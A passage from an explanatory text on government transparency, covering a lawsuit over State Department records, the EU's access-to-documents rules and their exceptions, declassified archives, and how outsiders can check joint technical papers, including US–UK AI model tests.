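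Hollis adds that compliance has become worse since March 2025. He was writing in Lawfare, a legal publication whose publisher is suing the department over missing and late texts, but on 31 August 2026 a judge found enough in the complaint to let most of it go ahead. The lawsuit concerns subjects such as deportation deals and defence agreements in the Middle East (Wilczynski, 2026, *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*). Lawsuits of this kind can force the release of a document only if somebody already knows it exists.

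### Documents on request, and after decades

Under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's main rule on access to documents, any EU citizen or resident can ask for documents that the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission holds, without giving a reason. These include emails and records of meetings as well as finished agreements. The institution normally has 15 working days to answer and must release the harmless parts of a document even if it withholds the rest.

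The regulation requires institutions to refuse access when disclosure would undermine defence or international relations. For some other interests, such as commercial secrets, they must still release the document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The international relations exception has no such test, which makes it attractive to officials who want to withhold a document. The EU's Court of Justice limited the use of this exception in 2014, in a case about a legal opinion on talks with the United States over financial data. It held that an institution must explain how disclosure would "specifically and actually" harm the interest it wants to protect.

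The rule fails when an institution applies the exception too broadly or takes too long. The Commission did both when Wetzels requested papers on the Trade and Technology Council. Outsiders learned how weak its refusal was only because the Ombudsman's staff could read the documents. An applicant without such help sees only the institution's description of what it is withholding.

The EU's exceptions to disclosure generally last no more than 30 years, though sensitive documents can stay closed for longer. Other governments also release old papers, and people outside government needed these to compare the hotline messages of 1967 with what American and Soviet officials were doing at the time. A rival can learn little of current value from such papers, but governments release them selectively and too late for voters to act on them. Outsiders can tell that the released record is incomplete mainly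 from its gaps, such as the many hotline messages that historians still could not readily obtain in 2017. Papers from the other side can sometimes fill these gaps, but Moscow has opened far fewer files than Washington.

### Joint technical papers

Specialists from two governments can publish methods and results while keeping the discussions behind them private. Other researchers can then check the work, as they could with the American and British tests of two AI models in 2024 and the folic acid study in China. This arrangement suits subjects in which a result reveals little about how a system works, but would not suit an inquiry into a near-collision between submarines.

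Joint papers can mislead by omitting awkward findings. Outsiders can look for tests that the partners announced but did not report, and can repeat tests that use public materials. They have to take some of the most sensitive results on trust, because those tests rely on private materials. It is easier to notice when the partners publish less, as the American and British institutes did after their joint reports of 2024.
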